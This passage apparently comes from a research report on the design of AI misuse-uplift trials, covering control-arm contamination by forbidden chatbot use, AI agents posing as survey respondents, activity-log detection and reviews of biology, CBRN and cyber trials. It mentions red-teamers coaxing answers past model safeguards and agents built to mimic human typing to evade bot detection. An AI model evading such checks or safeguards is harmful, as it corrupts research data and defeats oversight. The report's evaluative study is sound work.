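Both arguments also rest on the assumption that the attacker goes ahead. Trial participants do so because the researchers set the task, but outside a trial the number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try. Suppose 10 people would attempt an attack without AI and 20% would succeed, giving 2 successes. If AI raises the success rate to 50% and the number of attempts stays the same, there are 5 successes, or 2.5 times as many. If a confident, reassuring chatbot also persuades 10 more people to try, there are 10 successes, five times as many as without AI, but the trial would still show only a 2.5-fold increase. If the chatbot instead explains the dangers so clearly that half of the original 10 give up, there are 2.5, only slightly more than without AI.

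Remote trials may even create a small fear of exposure that affects the control arm more than the treatment arm. Participants at home may not want searches about a dangerous subject in their browsing history or on their own internet connection. The control arm has no tool except search, while the treatment arm can put questions to a model on the researchers' platform. If the control arm searches less thoroughly for this reason, the trial will overstate uplift. Participants on site are less likely to have this worry if they work on laptops that belong to the study, as in Hong and colleagues' trial.

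## Forbidden AI use and AI agents posing as participants

A control participant who is reluctant to search can ask a chatbot instead. The rules forbid it, but nobody is watching a participant at home, who can easily open a chatbot in another browser tab.

In most web experiments, secret AI use makes the answers less human. In an uplift trial, a control participant who secretly uses AI has in effect joined the treatment arm, because the forbidden tool is the treatment. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating than in a drug trial, where control patients probably couldn't get the drug. Telling people not to use a chatbot may even add to the temptation by suggesting that one would help.

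### How contamination shrinks the estimate

Suppose a share c of the control arm uses AI exactly as the treatment arm does. If p_C and p_T are the true success rates without and with AI, the trial records

control rate = (1 − c) × p_C + c × p_T

Subtracting this from p_T gives

observed difference = (1 − c) × (p_T − p_C)

If the true rates are 20% in the control arm and 50% in the AI arm, and a quarter of the control arm cheats, the measured control rate is 27.5%. The difference between the arms falls from 30 percentage points to 22.5, the ratio from 2.5 to 1.8, and the odds ratio from 4.0 to 2.6.

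When success without AI is rare, a small amount of AI use in the control arm distorts the ratio of success rates far more than the difference between them. Suppose the true rates are 1% without AI and 10% with it, and 5% of the control arm uses AI. The difference falls only from 9 points to about 8.6, but the control rate rises to 1.45% and the ratio falls from 10 to 6.9. If a fraction c of the control arm uses AI, the measured ratio can't exceed 1/c, however useful the model is. If a fifth of the control arm cheats, the ceiling is 5, the level of uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues used as an example of a safety concern.

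Contamination can also hide the fact that nobody can do a task without AI. If 40% of people succeed with the model, and five control participants secretly use it, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The control group's success rate would then be above zero, making the task appear possible without AI.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of responses reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as the formula predicts. In another simulation they cite, a 4.4% rate of AI assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points, so AI use doesn't shrink the effect in every kind of experiment.

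### Correcting for a known rate of cheating

Researchers who know c can divide the observed difference by 1 − c. In the first example, 22.5 divided by 0.75 gives the true 30 points. People who would use AI in either arm score the same in both, so the whole difference comes from people who follow the rules. Dividing by their share therefore gives their average gain.

That figure is right for the whole sample only if the cheaters would gain as much from AI as everyone else. Suppose rule-followers gain 24 points and the quarter who cheat gain 48, perhaps because they have more practice with chatbots. The true average gain is 30 points, but the trial measures 18, and the correction raises that only to 24. This matters especially in a misuse trial, because people who break the rules may resemble attackers more than rule-followers do.

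The correction also assumes that AI helps cheaters as much as it helps the treatment arm. Hong and colleagues supplied models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, whereas a control participant's own chatbot might refuse to answer. If AI raises the cheaters' success rate by 15 points instead of 30, the measured difference is 26.25 points, and dividing by 0.75 gives 35 instead of the true 30. Researchers also have to know c. If they catch only half of the cheaters, they will divide 22.5 by 0.875 and report 25.7. And if some of the treatment arm never opens the model, dividing by 1 − c doesn't give the effect of using it.

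Dividing by 1 − c doesn't correct the ratio. To do that, researchers have to subtract the cheaters' successes and recover the true control rate, which in the first example is (27.5 − 0.25 × 50) / 0.75, or 20%. The correction also doesn't restore lost precision. If a quarter of the control arm cheats, a trial needs nearly 80% more participants to detect the same effect.

Excluding participants who cheat can introduce a different error. Suppose that without AI, a quarter of each arm would succeed 5% of the time and the rest 25% of the time. If the weaker quarter of the control arm cheats and the researchers remove them, the control arm's measured success rate is 25% instead of 20%. The treatment arm keeps its weaker quarter, so its success rate stays at, say, 50%, and the measured difference is 25 points instead of 30.

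### Three forms of LLM pollution

In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) use "LLM pollution" to mean the involvement of language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. They distinguish partial mediation, full delegation and spillover.

In partial mediation, a person uses a model for some of the task, such as translating the instructions or drafting an answer. This contaminates the control arm, although someone who only has their English corrected gains less than someone who asks for the answer. Participants in the treatment arm are allowed to use AI, but they may use their own chatbot instead of the one supplied. The trial then measures the effect of a mixture of models, and the researchers' chat logs are incomplete.

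In full delegation, an AI agent (a program that can operate a web browser by itself) completes the study for the participant. The agent scores roughly what the model would score alone, whichever arm it is in. If 10% of participants in each arm delegate to agents that succeed 60% of the time, true success rates of 20% and 50% would be measured as 24% and 51%. The difference between the arms would fall from 30 points to 27, and the ratio from 2.5 to 2.1.

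When participants delegate tasks to AI, their pay also stops depending on their own effort. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 AI models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. Average accuracy ranged from 100% on addition to 25% on small sudoku puzzles, and newer models generally did better. Offering the models money made no difference. Running them cost a small fraction of what a participant would typically earn for the same work.

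A ban on AI in the control arm could make agents less common there than in the treatment arm. In tests in February 2026 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Claude's browser agent completed an ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but refused all 30 times when asked to answer without AI. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of 30 ordinary surveys and 7 of 30 with that request. If agents make up 10% of the treatment arm and none of the control arm, the measured difference in the example is 31 points, which is slightly too high.

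Spillover is a change in people's behaviour caused by their experience or expectations of AI, even when they aren't using it. One example is doubt about whether a partner is human. Another is the belief that everyone uses chatbots now, which could make cheating seem acceptable to the control arm. Relying on AI may also make people worse at working without it, which would lower the control arm's score and increase the measured uplift. Rilla and colleagues warn that measures against AI use can make spillover worse by reminding participants that AI might be present.

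### How often participants use AI

The best measurement comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who observed AI use directly instead of inferring it from writing style. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.00% of submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), and they detected no rise over time.

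About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. Counting everyone who used it as a full member of the treatment arm would therefore exaggerate the contamination.

The rate of AI assistance in an uplift trial could easily be higher than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and they excluded studies longer than two hours. They also had no histories from other chatbots, although about three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. The rate could also be lower, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users and counted assistance even when the study allowed it.

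*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer comparison, a trial in Argentina in which 1,174 adults answered a business email with or without an AI assistant. They could earn up to about $18 for roughly 20 minutes' work, more than 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage. In the control arm, 31% left the page during the task. The researchers judged that 13% had broken the rules, 6% on direct evidence and 7% because the length of their answer jumped.

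AI access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among more educated ones. If the 13% cheating rate applied to both groups and cheaters got the full benefit of AI, the corrected gains would be about 1.43 and 0.96. Cruces and colleagues used intention-to-treat analysis, so their estimates are conservative.

In short surveys, suspected AI use can vary widely by platform. In summer 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* flagged suspected AI use by 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This is an upper limit on AI use, because people copy text for other reasons. After the researchers blocked pasting and added other safeguards, 4.7% tried to copy or paste.

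The table applies some of these rates to a trial with true success rates of 20% and 50%, assuming that everyone who cheats gets the full benefit of AI.

| Setting with a similar measured rate | Control arm using AI | Control rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0% | 20% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Prolific, all kinds of study | 1% | 20.3% | 29.7 points | 2.5 |
| Prolific, five-minute survey | 8% | 22.4% | 27.6 points | 2.2 |
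| Argentine trial with performance pay | 13% | 23.9% | 26.1 points | 2.1 |
| Mechanical Turk, five-minute survey | 84% | 45.2% | 4.8 points | 1.1 |

A trial on Mechanical Turk could therefore miss almost all of a large uplift. Supervision doesn't prevent all forbidden AI use. About 5% of the control arm in the on-site biology trial admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the trial's conclusions.

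### Are agents taking the surveys?

Fully automated respondents seem to be rare on most platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 comparison of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most about 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than the agents did.

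In a second, more worrying comparison, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of respondents, depending on the platform, failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The rate was 6% on Prolific, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. About 4% of the Prolific respondents were AI if people at home fail the tests as often as people tested in person, and fewer were if people at home are less attentive and so fail more often.

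The platforms have a commercial interest in this dispute. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the ten-platform comparison, employed two of its authors and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot inspect. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), called the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" in *The AI agent debate in online research*, while advertising a refund of twice the cost of any response from an agent. Leib Litman, who told the Association for Psychological Science that humans are the greater problem, co-founded CloudResearch, a rival platform.

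The political scientist Sean Westwood, who warned about AI agents posing as participants, built one that imitates human typing errors and mouse movements. This shows that evasion is possible, but not that it is common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent which can complete one survey may still be unable to keep an account on a platform that checks identity and tracks behaviour across studies. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, also think the alarm is exaggerated, but their evidence is about people using ChatGPT, not autonomous agents.

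Some apparent bots are people using false identities. Litman's team showed suspicious Mechanical Turk respondents pictures of objects such as an eggplant, and 96% used the Indian English names for them. Many seemed to be people in India who were pretending to live elsewhere. A study that recruits such people by mistake isn't testing the people it intended to test, and those with poor English have an extra reason to use a chatbot.

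### Bonuses make cheating pay

Performance bonuses encourage participants to work hard, but they also encourage the control arm to cheat. Suppose a control participant has a 20% chance of earning a $100 bonus, and secretly using AI would raise that chance to 50%. Cheating would then be worth $30 on average. It may also save four hours of work, worth another $32 to someone who values their time at $8 an hour.

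Workers who use AI when it is forbidden run little risk of punishment. The records that Sehgal and colleagues examined included 60 AI-assisted submissions for which the instructions clearly prohibited AI and researchers had made a payment decision. The researchers approved all 60, though a few may have noticed the AI use and paid anyway.

A flat fee removes the $30 gain from cheating, but cheating still saves time. Hourly pay also removes most of the reason to finish early, but participants can then earn just as much without trying. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off, and several of their interviewees preferred giving people incentives to follow the rules over relying on surveillance alone.

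Doubt about payment can either discourage or encourage forbidden AI use. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the researchers will pay values the higher chance of a bonus from cheating at $15 instead of $30, and so has less reason to cheat. But the same person is also less willing to spend four hours on the task, and using a chatbot is a quick way to finish.

### What activity logs can detect

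A web page can record typing, pasting, mouse clicks and each time a participant switches to another window. *A Penny for Your Prompts* flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted into the survey at least once per open question. A single copy or paste was weak evidence of AI use, since 30.7% of responses included one. Window switching produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. Fast completion wasn't a useful sign either, because suspected AI users took, if anything, longer than the others. The researchers had no independent record of who had used AI, so they couldn't measure how accurate their rules were.

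Logs are even less informative when the control arm is allowed to search the internet. Participants then have a legitimate reason to leave the page and copy text, and only a record of what they did in the other window could distinguish a search from chatbot use. They can also photograph the screen with a phone and type in a chatbot's reply. *A Penny for Your Prompts* considered retyping unlikely because it saves no time in a short survey, but on a hard question retyping is much quicker than working out the answer.

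Blocking paste has limits too. When the same researchers tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 13.7% of responses had no typing data, which suggests that some people had disabled the tracking. Claude's agent could fill in the protected survey because it entered text without pasting. It also produced no normal keyboard events, so missing typing data can be a sign of AI use.

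Strict rules may remove people who did nothing wrong. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) used full-screen warnings, restrictions on pasting and checks on writing patterns. In its second experiment, the researchers excluded 18 people from the groups writing alone and 17 from the groups with an AI assistant. People with an assistant had less reason to use another secretly, so some of those excluded may just have been distracted.

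Forbidden AI use is especially hard to detect in multiple-choice tests. Just over half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector for AI-written text checks only open-ended responses. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* says that nobody has independently tested the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to evade them.

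### When search includes AI

A participant can break a "no AI" rule by accident, because search engines now display AI-written summaries above their results. In *ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with ten programmers, a participant barred from using AI opened one of these summaries twice by mistake. The researchers kept the participant in the study because the participant had only glanced at the summaries and seemed to find them unhelpful. The control arm had only five people, so this participant made up a fifth of it.

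Whether researchers should block these summaries depends on whether they want to compare the chatbot with no AI or with the tools most people already have. Suppose 20% of people succeed with search alone, 28% with search that includes AI summaries, and 50% with the chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is then 30 points over no AI and 22 points over existing tools. If half the control arm sees the summaries, the measured uplift would be 26 points, which is wrong for both comparisons.

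Using the tools people already have as the baseline can hide a gradual increase in danger. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. If success rises from 20% to 50% over three generations of models, and each trial gives the control arm the previous generation, every trial may show an uplift of only 10 percentage points.

### Contamination compared with doubts about partners and pay

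Contamination has a more predictable direction than the other distortions. If the model helps, control participants who secretly use it will make the uplift look smaller. In the earlier examples, doubt about a partner raised the estimated uplift from 15 points to 19 for a team task but lowered it from 20 to 12 for a scam task. Lost effort changed a true uplift of 30 points to anything between 18 and 36. Contamination at the Argentine rate would reduce the same 30 points to 26.

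The evidence for contamination is also stronger than the evidence that remote participants disbelieve promises of payment, and contamination affects many more tasks than doubts about partners do. The error is probably modest on a well-run platform, but it is in the direction that matters most for safety.

Loss of interest can make a trial overestimate or underestimate uplift, depending on whether bored control participants give up or use a forbidden chatbot. In the example where 40% of each arm lost interest, those with the chatbot pasted in the question and those without it gave up, which produced an overestimate of 36 points. If the bored control participants instead paste the question into a forbidden chatbot, the control rate rises from 12% to 30% and the measured uplift falls to 18 points, an underestimate.

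## What published misuse trials reveal about their participants

Whether doubt, low effort or secret AI use has distorted a real misuse trial depends on who took part and how they worked. The best-documented trials used paid staff or supervised laboratories. Published accounts of several others omit where participants worked or what they earned.

### Paid staff answering questions on a screen

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices in two groups. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months for $28 an hour. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did coding tasks for $50 an hour, usually one task each. The trial's odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) combines both groups.

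Most of the data came from one group of ten people. The published allocation of tasks implies about 394 attempts at written questions, all by this group, and about 60 attempts at coding tasks. The results on six of the trial's eight task sets therefore depend on how these ten people behaved.

Those ten alternated between the arms, doing one task with models and the next without, so any careless participant appears in both arms and the share of careless people stays equal. But participants could predict which arm came next, and they picked their own tasks from a shared sheet, though they were supposed to work on whichever question set had the fewest completed answers. They could have inflated the measured uplift by saving harder questions for their turns without AI, or reduced it by remembering what a model had taught them. There is no evidence that either happened. Zhang and colleagues assigned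 the coders to arms at random.

Most of the ten worked in person. Zhang and colleagues describe the coders' pay and procedure in an appendix but don't say where the coders worked, so the setting is unknown for 47 of the 57 participants.

Staff paid by the hour have little reason to doubt they will be paid, but they earn nothing extra for a correct answer. Participants recorded their best guess and their confidence every 30 minutes, and could stop when they felt they had made no real progress since the last record. Someone without AI who had lost interest could move on to another paid task without losing pay. Scores without AI barely changed over time, while scores with AI rose on most task sets. Search may have stopped helping early, but the same pattern would appear if people without AI stopped trying. Participants filled in a form after each task about where they had got stuck and what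 had helped, but it did not cover how hard they had tried or whether they trusted the researchers.

Participants also risked nothing by being wrong. Of those with models, 83.1% tried at least once to verify an answer. Even so, when participants with models reported complete confidence, they scored about 0.45 on average, compared with 0.35 for equally confident participants without models.

The researchers largely had to trust the control arm not to use AI, because they could log AI use only on their own platform. They argued that hourly staff had little to gain from cheating. This is reasonable for the written questions but harder to assess for coders whose working conditions are unknown. A few participants found some of the test questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting responses to one question set early and asked participants not to look at the answers to another.

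Software that coded participants' notes without knowing their trial arm applied the label "LLM refusal" at least once to 22% of control participants and 25% of those with models. The control figure is odd and worth checking. It may be a coding error, because the form asked control participants about working without a model. If the labels are right, some control participants had been using a model.

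On the only task that allowed the full 13 hours, people with models averaged 0.534 and people without them averaged 0.582, a difference within chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they removed much of the possible benefit of using a model by giving every participant the key scientific paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. About three-quarters of all attempts were at questions with a 90-minute limit, so the headline result is weak evidence about people who work for a whole day or longer.

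Two other results depend heavily on who took part and how much time they had. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices usually had up to 90. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, but some participants were experienced red-teamers, who are used to coaxing answers out of models. An ordinary beginner might give up sooner, especially one who worries about breaking a company's rules.

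### Supervised laboratory work

Hong and colleagues had much tighter control. They recruited 153 novices from the Boston area and paid them an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. The two arms worked in separate spaces, and tracking software recorded participants' activity. The researchers blocked AI, email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. The staff who assessed the work did not know which arm it came from.

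Hong and colleagues also measured effort with the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The two arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout. On average, participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Thirteen participants with models and 12 without left early or missed too many sessions. One arm is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large benefit by giving up. The questionnaire cannot show whether either arm worked as hard as a committed attacker would.

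Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it had. At home, this belief could have strongly tempted the group without models to cheat.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without would complete the core workflow. Actual completion was far lower and did not differ significantly between the arms. The models seemed more useful for growing cells, where participants with models succeeded about six days sooner, but people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at this task.

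Part of the null result comes from the models' mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, reanalysed one task in which participants chose components and a method at a computer, then moved to the laboratory bench. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. According to the original analysis, 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

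Many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them correct. Their notebooks, unlike the request forms, showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong components in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method, leaving only 29 with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

This explains why participants with models did no better than those without, but it does not show how large the uplift would have been with correct advice. Some of the participants who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work even with the right choice, and participants without models had to make the same choices.

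Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, which could change how reduced effort affects a trial. With an older model, a participant who typed a hasty question was more likely to get a bad answer, so carelessness tended to hide uplift. A newer model may answer the same question well, while a careless participant in the control arm still has to search, so carelessness could instead exaggerate uplift.

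In a smaller laboratory trial, the supervisors may have affected the result. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of such work. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. They worked separately on a harmless three-day task while supervisors watched. Three people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one without it. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

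Participants could then try again. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four out of five people with AI and three out of five without it eventually succeeded. The second total does not match their own account, which describes only two successes without AI, one on the first attempt and one on the second. An expert also helped anyone who was stuck. This kept people moving through the task, but it may have narrowed the gap between the groups if those without AI needed more help. An on-site result is not automatically the right standard for judging a remote trial.

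### Planning attacks and breaking into computers

The largest of these trials, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested an unreleased model at Amazon by having 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group planned with the model and two with ordinary search, each for six hours. One of the search groups then returned for four hours to revise its plans with the model. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

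Gupta and colleagues do not report where participants worked or what they earned. Participants entered their plans in an online workspace, and a facilitator checked on each group of about 5 to 15 people and reviewed their plans at the end. The groups could have met by video call or in a classroom. In either case, participants had a person to ask for help, which most crowdworkers do not have.

The researchers used role-play to try to give participants some of an attacker's motivation. Each participant received a page about an imaginary attacker's life and motives and wrote the plan in the first person. This may have helped people understand the task, but the experiments with imaginary prizes described above suggest that people are bad at predicting how cautious they would be in real danger.

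The grading instructions made allowances for participants' limited time. A plan that covered the necessary steps in brief notes could still score well for completeness if the grader was fairly sure that the writer could have added detail. This is fair to people who ran out of time, but it makes it harder to identify people who stopped trying.

Amazon's test for a material uplift required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only radiological planning met this requirement. The researchers also made the test stricter by applying a kind of correction for multiple comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues advise against in safety research. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from four more hours of work. Amazon later added safeguards,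 and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 people, conducted for Britain's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models. Participants attempted three sequences of linked hacking challenges, and nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without AI. On the easiest sequence, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical experience, but the estimates of uplift in completing a whole sequence were generally not statistically significant.

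AI helped novices most on the first questions in each sequence. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. Any uplift from motivation would not fully carry over to an attacker who was already determined.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those who were refused needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals were probably less of a problem in Zhang and colleagues' trial, where the participants were experienced, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, where the models had no safety classifiers.

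The cybersecurity result is already out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human participants and concluded that by April 2026 AI had made hacking much more accessible, even to people without special expertise. If an agent does most of the work, scores in the treatment arm would also depend less on participants' effort.

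### Small trials by AI companies

AI companies usually publish their uplift trials in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For a 2025 card, Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a bioweapon. According to Gupta and colleagues' review of earlier studies, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. Vaccaro and colleagues list the Opus 4 result as statistically significant and the Sonnet 4 result as not significant.

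In groups this small, one or two people can change the result considerably. If the true ratio is 1.9 but two of the eight people in a control arm give up and score zero, the control average falls by a quarter and the measured ratio becomes 2.53. There is no evidence that this happened in Anthropic's trial, but the published ratio alone is not enough to rule it out.

The ratio has also varied between trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, 2.1 from the model's system card and 1.5 from the later trial with Opus 4. Different participants, a different control arm or chance could explain the difference. On a separate virology task, the ratios were 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

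Anthropic still uses human trials in its safety testing. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two biology uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario, alongside expert red-teaming and automated tests.

Meta ran a cybersecurity trial in which 62 employee volunteers attempted a challenge with and without AI, and found no significant uplift. Such volunteers have good reason to believe that the study is genuine, but they may also care how their employer's model performs.

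The controlled trials from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because their results are not a guide to current models. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students on research tasks related to biological threats. People with a version of GPT-4 scored about 15% higher than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks with or without AI models from the summer of 2023, and the teams with models did slightly worse (a ratio of 0.94, p = 0.64).

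### The trials side by side

In the table, "undisclosed" means the researchers' own paper does not give the information. "Not in summary" means the trial's published summary, or another team's review of the trial, leaves the information out, although the full report may include it.

| Trial | Where people worked | Pay | Supervision | Belief or effort measured | Uplift found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
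| Zhang and colleagues, written questions (10 people) | Mostly in person | $28 an hour, mostly without bonuses | AI use logged on the study's platform | Progress and confidence every 30 minutes | Higher scores on all six task sets; odds ratio 4.16 with the coding tasks included |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding tasks (47 people) | Undisclosed | $50 an hour | AI use logged on the study's platform | Progress and confidence every 30 minutes | Higher scores on two tasks, none on the 13-hour task |
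| Hong and colleagues (153 people) | On site | Hourly wage and completion bonus | Staffed laboratory, tracking software, AI blocked | Effort, by questionnaire | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (10 people) | On site | Employees; any extra pay undisclosed | Observers present | Observers' notes only | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without, on the first attempt |
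| Gupta and colleagues (527 people) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Facilitators | None reported | Material uplift in radiological planning only |
| Aguirre and colleagues (157 people) | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | 18 points for novices on the easiest sequence; generally not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 (8 to 10 per condition) | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 |
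| Meta (62 people) | Not in summary | Internal volunteers; any pay not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 (100 people) | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Ratio of 1.15; not significant |
| RAND, 2024 (15 teams) | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Ratio of 0.94; not significant |

None of these accounts mentions asking participants whether they believed they would be paid. Doubts about partners matter less in these trials than in manipulation and scam trials. None of the accounts describes recruiting anonymous crowdworkers, so the research on distrustful crowdworkers is more useful as a warning about future trials than as an explanation of these results.

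### Why the two best-known biology trials disagree

Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift, while Hong and colleagues found none on their main outcome. Most of the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions were working in person, so the gap should not be attributed to whether participants worked remotely or on site.

The trials also differed in almost every other way. Zhang and colleagues scored answers on a screen, set a 90-minute limit for most questions, and included experienced red-teamers. Hong and colleagues' trial required skilled work by hand, and its participants, mainly undergraduates, had 156 hours in the laboratory. Both trials used models from 2025, but the selection of models and the safeguards differed.

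The trials also differed in supervision. Weaker enforcement of the AI ban cannot explain why Zhang and colleagues found more uplift, because control participants who use AI despite the ban shrink the estimate. Participants making less effort could have inflated it, but neither trial provides a way to calculate by how much.

The choice of task alone can produce a gap of this size. Zhang and colleagues assigned their coders to tasks at random and paid them all the same hourly rate. On one task, people with models scored 4.7 times as high as people without them (0.778 and 0.167). On the 13-hour task, the ratio was 0.9, close to the 0.8 for the main outcome in Hong and colleagues' laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' two ratios are imprecise because only about 15 people attempted each task, but they come from the same trial and pool of recruits.

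When two trials differ in several ways, the gap between their results doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Suppose moving from a screen to a laboratory bench lowers uplift by 15 percentage points, and working at home raises measured uplift by 3. A remote screen-based trial would then show 18 points more uplift than an on-site laboratory trial. If working at home instead lowered measured uplift by 3 points, the gap would be 12. The remote trial shows more uplift in both cases, so that result alone can't establish whether working at home raises or lowers measured uplift.

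To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would have to randomly assign people to do the same task remotely or on site, with and without AI. Gupta and colleagues' review of eleven studies, including their own, lists none that did this, and RAND's summary of its cybersecurity trial mentions no such comparison.

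## Designing a remote trial that participants believe and follow

A team running a remote trial can reduce most of these distortions, but every remedy has a cost, and some introduce new distortions. Suppose the team from the pendulum-clock example moves its trial online. The 120 beginners work at home for four hours, half of them with a chatbot, and the team pays everyone $20 an hour, or $9,600 in all. These amounts and the prices below are illustrative.

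### Recruitment and identity checks

Duplicate accounts, false identities and AI agents enter a trial at recruitment. Arechar and colleagues turned away anyone whose internet address had already connected to their server, and admitted only workers with at least 90% of their past tasks approved. Address checks also block people who share a connection. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, cautions that such checks may conflict with European data protection law. It advises against relying on approval rates alone, and recommends a short first study to find careful participants for the main one.

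The clock team could pay 300 people $4 each for a 20-minute task, then check the identity documents of the best 150 on ten-minute video calls. This would take $1,200 and 25 hours of staff time. Someone else could still do the work later, though a brief unannounced call during the work would help. Vetting also selects for conscientious people who don't mind giving their names, and attackers may be neither conscientious nor willing to give theirs.

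The $4 payment also gives participants some evidence that the team pays. Suppose a participant starts out 70% confident that the researchers are honest, and that one dishonest team in five would pay the $4. Once the money arrives, the participant should be 92% confident. But a team hoping for four hours of free work has reason to pay a small sum first. If half of dishonest teams would pay the $4, confidence should rise only to 82%.

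### A promise not to deceive

Prolific's *What are deception studies?* allows researchers to tell participants that an AI bot is another participant or, when the design requires it, to offer a bonus that isn't real. Participants must have agreed to deception studies in general, and researchers must explain the deception afterwards, but participants can't tell beforehand which studies are deceptive.

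A promise of honesty is therefore weak evidence by itself, because a deceptive study could contain the same words. The clock team can support its promise by naming an institution and an ethics board that participants can look up and contact. Arechar and colleagues protected their reputation on a website where workers review the people who hire them. A team could also recruit only people who have declined deception studies, if the platform allows it. The platform's rules would then support the promise, though these participants may be unusually suspicious.

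The team must also be able to keep its promise. Prolific counts deliberately withholding information as deception, so a team that conceals the purpose of its trial may have to label the trial a deception study even if every statement is true. The team could promise participants that everything it tells them is true, and tell them that it will explain some things only at the end.

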